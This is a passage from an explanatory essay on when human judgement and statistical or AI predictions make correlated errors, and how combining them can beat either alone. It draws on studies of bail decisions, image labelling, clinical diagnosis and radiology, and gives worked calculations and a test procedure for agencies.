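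A bias shared by a risk tool and a person is hard to notice because it can make both look accurate. Suppose 40% of defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. Police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and half of them in the other, so the recorded rates are 30% and 20%. A tool trained on arrests will predict these rates, and so may an officer who has spent years seeing who comes back to court. Both are perfectly calibrated against the arrest record, but they understate reoffending by 10 percentage points in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second, and wrongly rate people from the first as higher risk. Someone who correctly gave every defendant a 40% risk would have a higher error than either when measured against that record.

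A hybrid model trained on the same arrests would keep this bias, because departing from it would lower the model's measured accuracy. More cases of the same kind would not remove the bias.

Errors in past records can also mislead both people and risk tools. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, imagine a city in which half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A tool without data on race has to treat every past arrest as equally strong evidence of risk, and an officer who reads only the list of arrests would do the same. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a tool with data on race could learn that an arrest is weaker evidence for minority residents, although current discrimination law restricts some such corrections. To learn this, the tool must be trained to predict an outcome that is recorded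 reliably, such as whether the defendant missed a court date. If it is trained to predict new arrests, and half of those of minority residents are also false, it will learn to predict false arrests.

They also suggest using convictions instead of arrests, or using only more serious offences, for which police may have less discretion. These changes can reduce the bias, but a conviction still begins with an arrest, so offences that the police never discover are still missing from the data.

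### Outcomes that nobody sees

In bail cases, the outcome is missing for every defendant who stays in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes the correlation between judges' errors and risk tools' errors especially hard to measure, because judges decide which outcomes can be observed.

Suppose a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 60% risk of rearrest. A judge releases 40 of them, and police rearrest 12, or 30%. The tool may be right about the group as a whole, and the judge may have picked out the safer defendants. In that case, 48 of the 60 she detained would have been rearrested if released, making 60 out of 100. Or the tool may overstate everyone's risk and the judge's choices may be no better than random, in which case only 18 of the 60 would have been rearrested. The records would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the judge adds a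 lot of information or none.

Some shared mistakes also never appear in the data. If the tool and the judge both wrongly expect a new arrest, the judge detains the defendant and nobody learns that they were wrong. Researchers cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that is not in the record.

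One partial solution uses differences between judges. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. If courts assign cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of every 100 and strict judges release 75. Researchers know the outcomes of the 90, so they can use the tool to pick the 15 with the highest predicted risk and treat them as detained. They then compare the remaining 75 with the 75 whom the strict judges released. If fewer of the tool's 75 have a new arrest, the tool was better than the strict judges at choosing the additional people to detain.

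Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that this works because the tool only shrinks a group whose outcomes are already known. Researchers cannot use the method to tell which of the ten defendants detained by lenient judges would have been safe to release. It also compares groups, so it does not give the correlation between a tool's and a judge's errors on individual cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on the heuristics researchers currently use.

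### Do judges know more than the tool?

Judges may make different mistakes from a tool if they have useful information the tool lacks. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the tool's data "longer" because it covers many more cases, and the judge's "wider" because it includes more about each case.

According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, a judge who knows facts the tool lacks may use them to correct its errors, or she may draw the wrong conclusion from them. In the second case, a tool with the same facts would still disagree with her and be right.

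Judges rarely record their predictions, but in a study Gottfredson published in 1999, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, had written down predictions of recidivism for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the correlation between these predictions and what had happened 20 years later was only about 0.2. If half of the defendants reoffended, that corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.61. Mental health professionals have also done poorly at predicting violence. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which 30 psychologists and psychiatrists predicted violence by 40 patients from written case material, with a correlation of 0.12. Judgements with low accuracy could still add something to a score, and this study did not test what the professionals might learn from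 seeing patients in person.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the role of private information more directly in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City. Bail suits this test because the law ties the decision closely to a prediction, which in New York is mainly whether the defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this and found that judges were releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. The algorithm also did better than the judges on new arrests and violent crime, even though it was trained only on missed court dates.

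Kleinberg and colleagues built a "predicted judge", a model that predicts the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The model leaves out everything that is not in the record, including any useful private information, the judge's mood and her reaction to the defendant's appearance. If these unrecorded factors helped on balance, real judges should have done better than the predicted judge, but they did worse. The researchers concluded that the unrecorded factors added noise on balance, because the harm from inconsistency outweighed the benefit of private information.

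Research on the lens model had found the same pattern in other fields. Replacing a person with a linear formula fitted to her own judgements changes her achievement from ra to G·Re. In Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 tasks, this raised average achievement from 0.55 to 0.64. Some of the noise comes from influences unrelated to the case. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after unexpected losses by the state university's football team.

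### Noise on balance is not an absence of knowledge

Judges may have useful private information even though they did worse than the predicted judge. The officer with an achievement of 0.41 would also do worse than a formula that predicts her own judgements, which would reach 0.45. She would need a C of more than about 0.17 to beat it. Her C of 0.1 still means that she knows something the cues do not capture, and a classifier could use it by giving her judgement a small weight. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a real judge with a predicted one, but the question for a hybrid model is whether the judge's decision improves a prediction that already uses the recorded facts.

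Another objection is that decisions reflect preferences as well as predictions. A judge may detain a defendant she considers low-risk because she thinks the possible harm is especially serious. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) therefore counts a pattern of decisions as a systematic prediction mistake only if it comes from misjudging the risk of groups with given recorded characteristics, rather than from the judge's preferences. Economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a method for separating the two and applied it to 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make such mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a minimum, so it does not show that the other judges predict well, but it does mean that preferences and private information cannot explain all of the judges' apparent errors.

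The strongest reply to Kleinberg and colleagues is that an average over all judges can hide a few who use private information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a tool's recommendation and can override it. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient. They estimated outcomes for defendants a judge detained by extrapolating from the results of other judges who released similar people.

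On average, judges' overrides of the tool raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The judges who beat the tool had about as many years of experience as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

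The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, which suggests that the difference came from how they used unrecorded information. Angelova and colleagues checked this by comparing each group with a model of its decisions. The better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges also put too much weight on a defendant's out-of-state address. After hearing that someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

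This is good evidence that some judges have useful private information, though the explanation for why they do better is more tentative. The estimates depend on the extrapolation, although several alternative versions gave similar results. The judges had also seen the tool's recommendation, so their judgements were not independent of it. A hybrid model that gave every judge the same weight would mix the useful overrides of one judge in ten with the mostly unhelpful overrides of the rest. A model that learned a separate weight for each judge could use the better judges' information, if it had enough cases from each.

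In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Courts could record some of the facts the better judges use and add them to the tool. The tool's predictions would improve, but the tool and these judges would then make more of the same mistakes, so combining them would help less.

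## Cases where combining beats both, and how to test for one

Some combinations of human and statistical predictions have been more accurate than either alone. In an early example from 1990, Blattberg and Hoch averaged managers' sales forecasts with those of statistical models, and the averages were more accurate than either set of forecasts. Two later studies, of photographs and medical cases, show how the mistakes of people and programs can differ.

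### Labelling photographs

People and programs can make different mistakes even when both have the same information. In the image study by Steyvers and colleagues, 145 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks from the 2010s classified the same photographs and gave a probability for every category.

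For some photographs, all six people who saw them were unsure and at most one was right, while at least four of the five networks were right. For other photographs, all six people were confident and correct, but at most one network was. The people and the networks were given the same images, so the difference must have come from how they process them.

Almost any second opinion helps a little, so Steyvers and colleagues set a harder test than beating the better of the person and the network alone. The two together had to be more accurate than two people together and than two networks together. An organisation can use this test to decide whether its second opinion should come from a person or a program.

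Their condition for passing this test depends on how far apart the two are in accuracy and how correlated they are. Let dH and dM be the separations of the person and the network, r the correlation between them, rHH the correlation between two people, and rMM the correlation between two networks. If all their scores have the same spread, the mixed pair wins when

(dH² + dM² − 2·r·dH·dM)/(1 − r²)

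is larger than both 2·dH²/(1 + rHH) and 2·dM²/(1 + rMM). The first expression is the squared separation of two combined scores from the bell-curve model, and the other two are the same formula for a pair of equals.

Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between networks. With these values, the weaker partner cannot be far behind:

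| Correlation between person and network | If the network is stronger, the person needs | If the person is stronger, the network needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | at least 72% of the network's separation | at least 79% of the person's separation |
| 0 | at least 41% | at least 48% |

In 320 comparisons with different networks and amounts of distortion, the mixed pair won only within a fairly narrow band of this kind. A person paired with AlexNet, a network with low accuracy on these images, did not always beat two people. Within the band, though, pairing a person with a network less accurate than they were could still give better results than pairing two people.

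Confidence ratings accounted for part of the success. On the most distorted photographs, the combination was right 74.8% of the time when it used all the available information. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the people's confidence and to 70.1% without the networks' confidence. It was 63.6% without either and without a correction for the categories that people and networks each tended to confuse.

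### Diagnosing patients

Two sources have more chance to correct each other when a question has many possible answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 40,762 physician responses to 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each response was a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

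To combine the lists, they gave each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's past accuracy, then added up the points for each diagnosis. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and a model with the same weight lists the blood clot first and heart failure second. The blood clot gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the combined list starts with the blood clot, which the physician had ranked second.

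Adding one physician improved the results of every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding even the weakest model to physicians' diagnoses usually helped slightly. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also improved the group's results.

Physicians often found the correct diagnosis when a model missed it, and vice versa. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and a single physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

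The mistakes also differed in content. Zöller and colleagues matched diagnoses using a medical dictionary of more than 83,000 disorders, so two sources could both be wrong without giving the same answer. When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did, so agreement between a physician and a model was a fairly good sign that both were right. Yes-or-no predictions of rearrest lack this advantage, because two wrong answers about the same defendant always agree.

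Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. The platform's editors may choose cases for their educational value, which leaves out many simple ones, and the study did not cover treatment. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. In the study, adding physicians helped the best model least, so the gain could well be smaller with a current model.

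### Opportunity and risk

Newer work has found plenty of room for improvement but no reliable way to achieve it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) covers 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when people check the work of AI systems. Some were about whether a plan was unsafe or an AI system was being deceptive, and others were about facts or reasoning. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters, took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer, and compared it with the answers of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

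They describe the room for improvement with two quantities. Opportunity is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is right. Risk is the share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong. The table shows both for Sonnet and raters who had no help from AI.

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% (risk) |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% (opportunity) | 22.0% |

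Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the raters on 62.5%. An oracle choosing between them would be right on 78.0%. The oracle's gain over the better of the two is always the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here is the opportunity, at 12.7 percentage points.

In practice, a combination cannot capture the opportunity without incurring some of the risk. If a rule starts with Sonnet's answers and switches to the raters' in some cases, its accuracy is Sonnet's accuracy, plus the part of the opportunity it captures, minus the part of the risk it incurs. Switching at random in half of all cases would capture 6.35 points of opportunity and incur 7.75 points of risk, lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. A rule that captures 60% of the opportunity must incur no more than about 30% of the risk to gain three points.

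Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. No rule consistently beat the better of the two alone. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single source. A rule chosen in advance would probably have done slightly worse.

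Confidence only weakly predicted who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for Gemini's stated confidence and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the raters. Shi and colleagues also asked a language model to assign each question to people or the AI, using written rules about where people tend to do better that were based on an earlier study of other tasks. Following its choices was about one point less accurate on average across the eight datasets than using the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

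People were still a better complement to an AI model than a second model was. The correlation between people's mistakes and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. But a lower correlation only increases what an oracle could gain by always choosing the better of the two predictions. That potential gain was even larger in the Broward County data, about 16%, and the hybrid models there gained little either.

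These results do not contradict the medical study. Shi and colleagues used lay raters, and most of their rules chose one of two answers, whereas the medical study merged ranked lists from physicians and models. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Shi and colleagues also looked for tasks on which an AI model scored below 70% in a trial, so there is probably less to gain from combining on tasks where AI is more accurate.

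### When relative strength varies between types of case

Donahue and colleagues use a simple model to explain when relying more on the person in some cases and more on the tool in others can improve prediction. They divide cases into types and assume that the combination's error on each type lies between the tool's and the person's. The combination can therefore beat both overall, even though it never beats both on any one type.

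Suppose half of all defendants are younger and half are older. The tool has a lower mean squared error for the younger ones, and the officer has a lower one for the older ones. The combination gives more weight to the tool for younger defendants and to the officer for older ones.

| | Tool's error | Officer's error | Weight on the officer | Combination's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger defendants | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.185 |
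| Older defendants | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.195 |
| All defendants | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.50 on average | 0.190 |

The combination's overall error is 0.190, lower than the tool's 0.20 and the officer's 0.22. The tool's error minus the officer's is −0.10 for younger defendants and +0.06 for older ones. Multiplying each difference by the weight on the officer for that group gives −0.025 and +0.045. Their average, 0.01, is the combination's reduction in error compared with the tool.

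Written generally, with a for the tool's error on a type, h for the person's and w for the weight on the person, the gain over the tool is:

average of w·(a − h) = (average of w)·(average of a − h) + covariance of w and (a − h)

The covariance measures how much the weight rises in the types where the person is relatively strong. When the tool is better overall, the first term is negative, and the combination beats both only if the covariance is large enough to offset it. In the example, the first term is −0.01 and the covariance is 0.02.

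If the officer's error were 0.02 higher than the tool's for both types, no weights between 0 and 1 could produce a gain, even if older defendants were much harder to predict. A gain requires the relative strength of the officer and the tool to vary between types. This can happen even when both do worse on the same type. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, a person has errors of 1.48 and 0.02 on two equally common types, and an algorithm has errors of 0.53 and 0.47. A combination has an average error of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the algorithm and 0.75 for the person.

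Donahue and colleagues prove that a combination that uses the same weight for everyone can never beat both predictors. With a weight of one half, the combination in the table would have an error of 0.21. The proof assumes that errors within a type do not cancel. A plain average of probabilities can break that assumption, as it did when the average of the tool and Officer A got all ten cases right. Their model therefore covers the gain from relying on the right predictor for each type, and averaging can add a further gain.

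However, in this model the combination raises the error for older defendants from 0.18, when the officer predicts alone, to 0.195. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a combination that beats both overall cannot also have a lower error than the person alone on every type. If the types correspond to age, sex or race, some group will not benefit from adding the tool.

To use such differences deliberately, an agency has to recognise the types before it knows the outcomes. Tan and colleagues could not do this with the Broward County data.

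### A test for one tool and one group of people

An agency can find out whether its own staff add anything to its own tool. The test has five steps:

1. Ask each officer for a probability, and record it before anyone shows them the score.
2. When the outcomes are known, count how often both were right, only the tool was right, only the officer was right, and both were wrong.
3. Calculate the covariance of their mistakes, which shows how much their overlap reduces the room for improvement.
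4. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the score and another that predicts it from the score and the officer's judgement.
5. Compare the two models on cases that neither has used, and give an interval for the difference.

The order in the first step matters because seeing a prediction changes the judgement. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, these raters were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. The opportunity for raters to correct Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7.1%. The researchers can't show that they assigned raters to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

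For the second and third steps, a cut-off turns both probabilities into yes or no. Count a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The covariance is then:

(share both wrong) − (share the tool got wrong) × (share the person got wrong)

For Sonnet and the raters, the covariance is 0.220 − 0.347 × 0.375, or about 0.09. If their mistakes had been independent, with the same accuracies, the opportunity would have been 21.7% and the risk 24.5%. The covariance lowers both by 9 points, to 12.7% and 15.5%. In the Broward County data, the covariance is about 0.07.

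These counts are easy to distort. In one dataset, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven answers per question from unaided raters but only about three from raters with help. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unaided raters looked better than they were, which reversed the apparent effect of the help. In another dataset, the software dropped about a quarter of the unaided raters' answers without warning because of how the raters had typed them. An agency should use the same number of people for every case and check whether missing answers are more common in one group.

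The fourth and fifth steps measure how much of the opportunity a model can use. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, is a simple, standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes. Both models should be fitted to the same past cases, so that neither gains an advantage merely by correcting the tool's calibration. To claim complementarity, the agency must also show that the combination beats a third model based on the judgement alone.

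The agency should choose the form of the models and the measure of success before looking at the test cases. If it expects officers to be better with a certain type of defendant, it can let the weight on their judgement vary with that type, but it should also name the type in advance. Cases that share content, such as two charges against the same person, should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Test cases from a later period are better than a random selection because they also show whether the rule still works as time passes.

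The difference for each test case is its squared error under the model without the judgement minus its squared error under the model with it. The gain is the average of these differences. Its 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of cases.

In an earlier example, an officer's rating moved a risk of 0.60 to either 0.55 or 0.65 and reduced the mean squared error by 0.0025. The differences for individual defendants then have a standard deviation of about 0.049. If a study observes exactly this gain, its interval depends on the number of test cases:

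| Test cases | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| 400 | −0.0023 to 0.0073 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 to 0.0046 |

With 400 cases, the interval includes zero, but it also includes a gain almost three times as large as the true one. The study was therefore too small to show whether the officer adds anything. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true gain, the agency would need about 3,000 test cases.

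### Comparing near-identical cases

Comparing fitted models can miss information if the models have the wrong form. For example, an officer's rating may matter only for certain defendants, and a simple regression would average that effect across all defendants. Alur and colleagues designed a test that does not require a model of either the outcome or the expert.

Suppose two defendants have the same recorded facts. The officer predicts a new arrest for one and not for the other, and police rearrest only one of them. If she uses nothing beyond the recorded facts, she is choosing between the two by chance, and swapping her predictions is as likely to improve her accuracy as to reduce it. If swapping makes her less accurate in most such pairs, she must know something that isn't in the recorded facts.

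The test pairs the most similar cases in the data and swaps the expert's predictions within each pair with probability one half. It repeats this many times and calculates the share of rounds in which the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones. That share is effectively the p-value, the probability of doing so well by luck alone.

They reached their finding about emergency physicians by applying this test to 3,617 patients who arrived at three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had such an outcome. The usual risk score for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, including blood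 pressure, pulse and haemoglobin.

The physicians did not look impressive on accuracy:

| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Bad outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Physicians admit many patients to avoid sending home someone who is seriously ill, so overall accuracy is a harsh measure of their judgement. But admitting only patients who scored above 1 caught almost as many bad outcomes with fewer admissions.

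The test still found strong evidence that physicians knew something the score did not reflect. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions changed the number of mistakes in only 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the swap added mistakes, which means the physicians had admitted the right patient of the two. Chance alone would almost never produce such a one-sided result. The physicians may have considered whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding more severe but are not part of the score.

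This finding applies to any algorithm that uses only those nine facts, however sophisticated. It does not show how much an algorithm would gain from the physicians' decisions. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence that the gain is not zero, so with enough pairs even a tiny gain would produce a very small p-value. Alur and colleagues say the test checks a necessary condition for complementarity, and they suggest also comparing fitted models on new cases.

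The test also assumes that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome, but in a hospital it might. An admitted patient is more likely to receive an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome and would make the decision to admit look right. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and that they also counted patients who had to come back. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it. In bail cases, the selective labels problem makes it worse.

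The test is also harder to use when many facts are recorded about each case. Alur and colleagues found many exact matches because they used nine facts that take only a few values each. Hardly any two defendants would match on all 137 items behind COMPAS, and pairing people who differ in relevant ways can make an expert seem to have private information when she has none. Matching defendants on the ten-point COMPAS score would provide plenty of pairs, but a positive result would then show only that the officer adds something to the score, not that she has private information.

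## When a person makes the final decision with the score in view

An officer who sees a risk score has to decide how much weight to give it and how much to give her own judgement, usually without knowing how accurate either has been. A hybrid model learns these weights from past cases. Seeing the score can also change the officer's judgement, in which case there are no longer two separate predictions to combine.

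### Anchoring on the score

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Suppose an officer working alone is as accurate as the tool, and their errors have a correlation r of 0.3. If she sees the score and gives it a weight of k, the error of her estimate is k times the tool's error plus 1 − k times her own. Its correlation with the tool's error is then:

(k + (1 − k)·r)/√(k² + (1 − k)² + 2·k·(1 − k)·r)

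The last column of the table shows her mean squared error as a multiple of what it was without the score.

| Weight on the score | Error correlation with the tool | Officer's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

She makes her most accurate estimate by moving halfway towards the score. Accuracy suffers when someone else treats that estimate as a second opinion. A court that averaged it with the score would give the score a total weight of 0.75, and the mean squared error would rise from 0.65 back to 0.74. A classifier could remove the score's share if she always moved by the same fraction, but she may move a long way for one defendant and hardly at all for another.

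Anchoring also makes the tool's mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a clerk enters another man's convictions in Daniel's record, and the tool gives Daniel a score of 0.90. Without seeing the score, the officer would have put the risk at 0.40, and a gap that large might lead someone to check the file. If she sees the score first and moves halfway toward it, she writes 0.65. Both figures now predict a new arrest, and her estimate seems to confirm a score that she partly copied.

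A prediction can affect which evidence a person looks at. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study of mammograms by Taib and colleagues, in which only false AI suggestions changed how radiologists searched the images. A false all-clear seems more dangerous than a false alarm, because it can make a radiologist search less thoroughly and miss a cancer. Radiologists coped fairly well with false alarms.

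### Counting shared evidence twice

Even someone who forms her own opinion before seeing the score can combine the two badly. She may show correlation neglect, which means treating them as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, and so counting that evidence twice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much independent evidence adds. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one positive result, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two independent positive results, it is 83.1%. But if the AI system reads the same X-ray in exactly the same way as the doctor, its result adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated the two results as independent would believe it was 83.1%.

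Most real cases lie between these extremes. Amin and colleagues model them with a quantity that a person and a tool both try to estimate, such as a defendant's underlying level of risk. They measure the quality of each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors:

- τ0 is the precision of what anyone would assume before looking at the case, such as the average for all defendants.
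- τH is the precision of the person's own evidence.
- τA is the precision of the tool's evidence.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the tool's evidence that the person already has. If a tool uses nine equally informative facts and an officer knows six of them, λ is 2/3.

In this model, the correlation between the errors in the two sets of evidence is λ·√(τA/τH), so it depends on both the overlap and how much each party knows.

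A person who believes that the sources are independent weights each one by its precision and divides by the total, T = τ0 + τH + τA. If she were right, her mean squared error would be 1/T. Overlap adds the product of her error and the tool's, counted twice. Each error is multiplied by its weight, τH/T or τA/T, and the covariance of the two errors is λ/τH, so the extra term is 2·(τH/T)·(τA/T)·(λ/τH). This simplifies to give her total error:

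1/T + 2λτA/T²

Suppose each fact about a defendant has a precision of 1, the officer knows ten facts, and the average for all defendants is worth another ten. Her mean squared error without the tool is 1/20, or 0.050. The tool uses three facts, two of which she already knows. With the score in view, T is 23 and her error rises slightly to 1/23 + 2 × (2/3) × 3/23², or 0.051, even though the score includes a fact she didn't know.

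The table repeats the calculation for tools that use more facts, with the same overlap of two-thirds. It shows all errors as multiples of the officer's error when she works alone.

| Facts the tool uses | Facts she already knows | Tool alone | Officer who neglects the overlap | Officer who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 6 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

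With three facts, the officer would predict better if she ignored the tool. With nine, she predicts better using the tool than either she or the tool would alone. With twelve, the tool still improves her judgement, but the court would do better to use the tool alone. An officer who allowed correctly for the overlap would do best in every row.

Amin and colleagues prove where these boundaries lie. Seeing the score makes the person worse than she would be alone if λ is more than 1/2 and τA is less than (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1), which is 6.7 in the example. If λ is below 1/2, even a weak tool helps her. She does worse than the tool alone once τA is greater than:

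(τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH)))/(4λ)

In the example, this is 11.1. Between 6.7 and 11.1, she beats both. More overlap narrows that range, and it disappears once λ reaches 1/2 + τH/(2(τ0 + τH)), which is 0.75 here.

They also argue that λ stays about the same as a tool improves, as long as the tool keeps using the same kind of information. If a tool adds facts at random from the criminal record, the proportion that the person already knows will stay roughly constant. Better tools therefore eventually outperform people who use them this way, unless people learn to allow for the overlap. However, the model assumes that the person knows how precise each source is and gives the tool the full weight its precision warrants. An experiment with radiologists suggests that people do neglect overlap but give a tool much less weight than the model assumes.

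### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist assessed some X-rays alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's predictions, and some with both. The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic program trained on 224,316 X-rays, which had no access to the clinical histories. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of conditions such as airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

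Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of each answer by its agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen the clinical history as well as the X-ray.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones raised the AUC to 0.88, so combining the two could improve prediction. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to those predictions but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4.0%.

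Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. They also became less accurate when they were already confident, without the AI, that the condition was absent. New information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake the radiologists were making.

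The analysis used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a condition is present to the probability that it is absent. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 both to her own log-odds and to whatever the AI adds to them. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour, their own opinion had a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. In that model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

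Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and the AI usually gives a probability of about 80% when an X-ray shows a certain kind of shadow. A radiologist sees such a shadow and puts the probability at 70%, but the AI gives 40%. That is low for such an X-ray, which suggests that the shadow is harmless, so she should lower her estimate. If she treats the AI as independent, however, she takes its 40% as further evidence of the condition, because it is well above 20%. With the estimated weights, she goes up from 70% to 73%.

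According to Agarwal and colleagues, neglecting the overlap leads radiologists to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction like this in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average gap between the radiologists' estimate and the specialists' verdict by 0.042 (the usual gap is about 0.22). An ideal reasoner would have reduced the gap by 0.085.

Giving the AI too little weight is a less serious mistake. On its own, it only means that radiologists gain less than they could, while treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own can make their predictions worse. Persuading them to trust the AI more without correcting that second mistake could therefore make their predictions worse too. If the radiologist in the example had given the AI's evidence full weight, their estimate would have gone from 70% to 85%, much further in the wrong direction.

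The researchers then used the AI's prediction for each case to work out who should decide it: the AI alone, a radiologist who could not see the prediction, or a radiologist who could. The AI did better alone than with a radiologist when it was confident that a condition was absent, while radiologists did better without the prediction when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the predictions did not save radiologists time. For airspace opacity, with a radiologist costing $10 a case, the best arrangement is for the AI to decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, but mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would have had them decide many more cases with the prediction in view.

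These results describe one program and radiologists who had only brief training with it. Seeing its predictions made 48% of them more accurate on average, so not all of them make the mistake, and more experience or feedback might reduce it. A newer program that could read clinical histories would also change the split between person and program. It would probably be more accurate, but it would use more of the same evidence as the radiologist.

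### Evidence from other tasks

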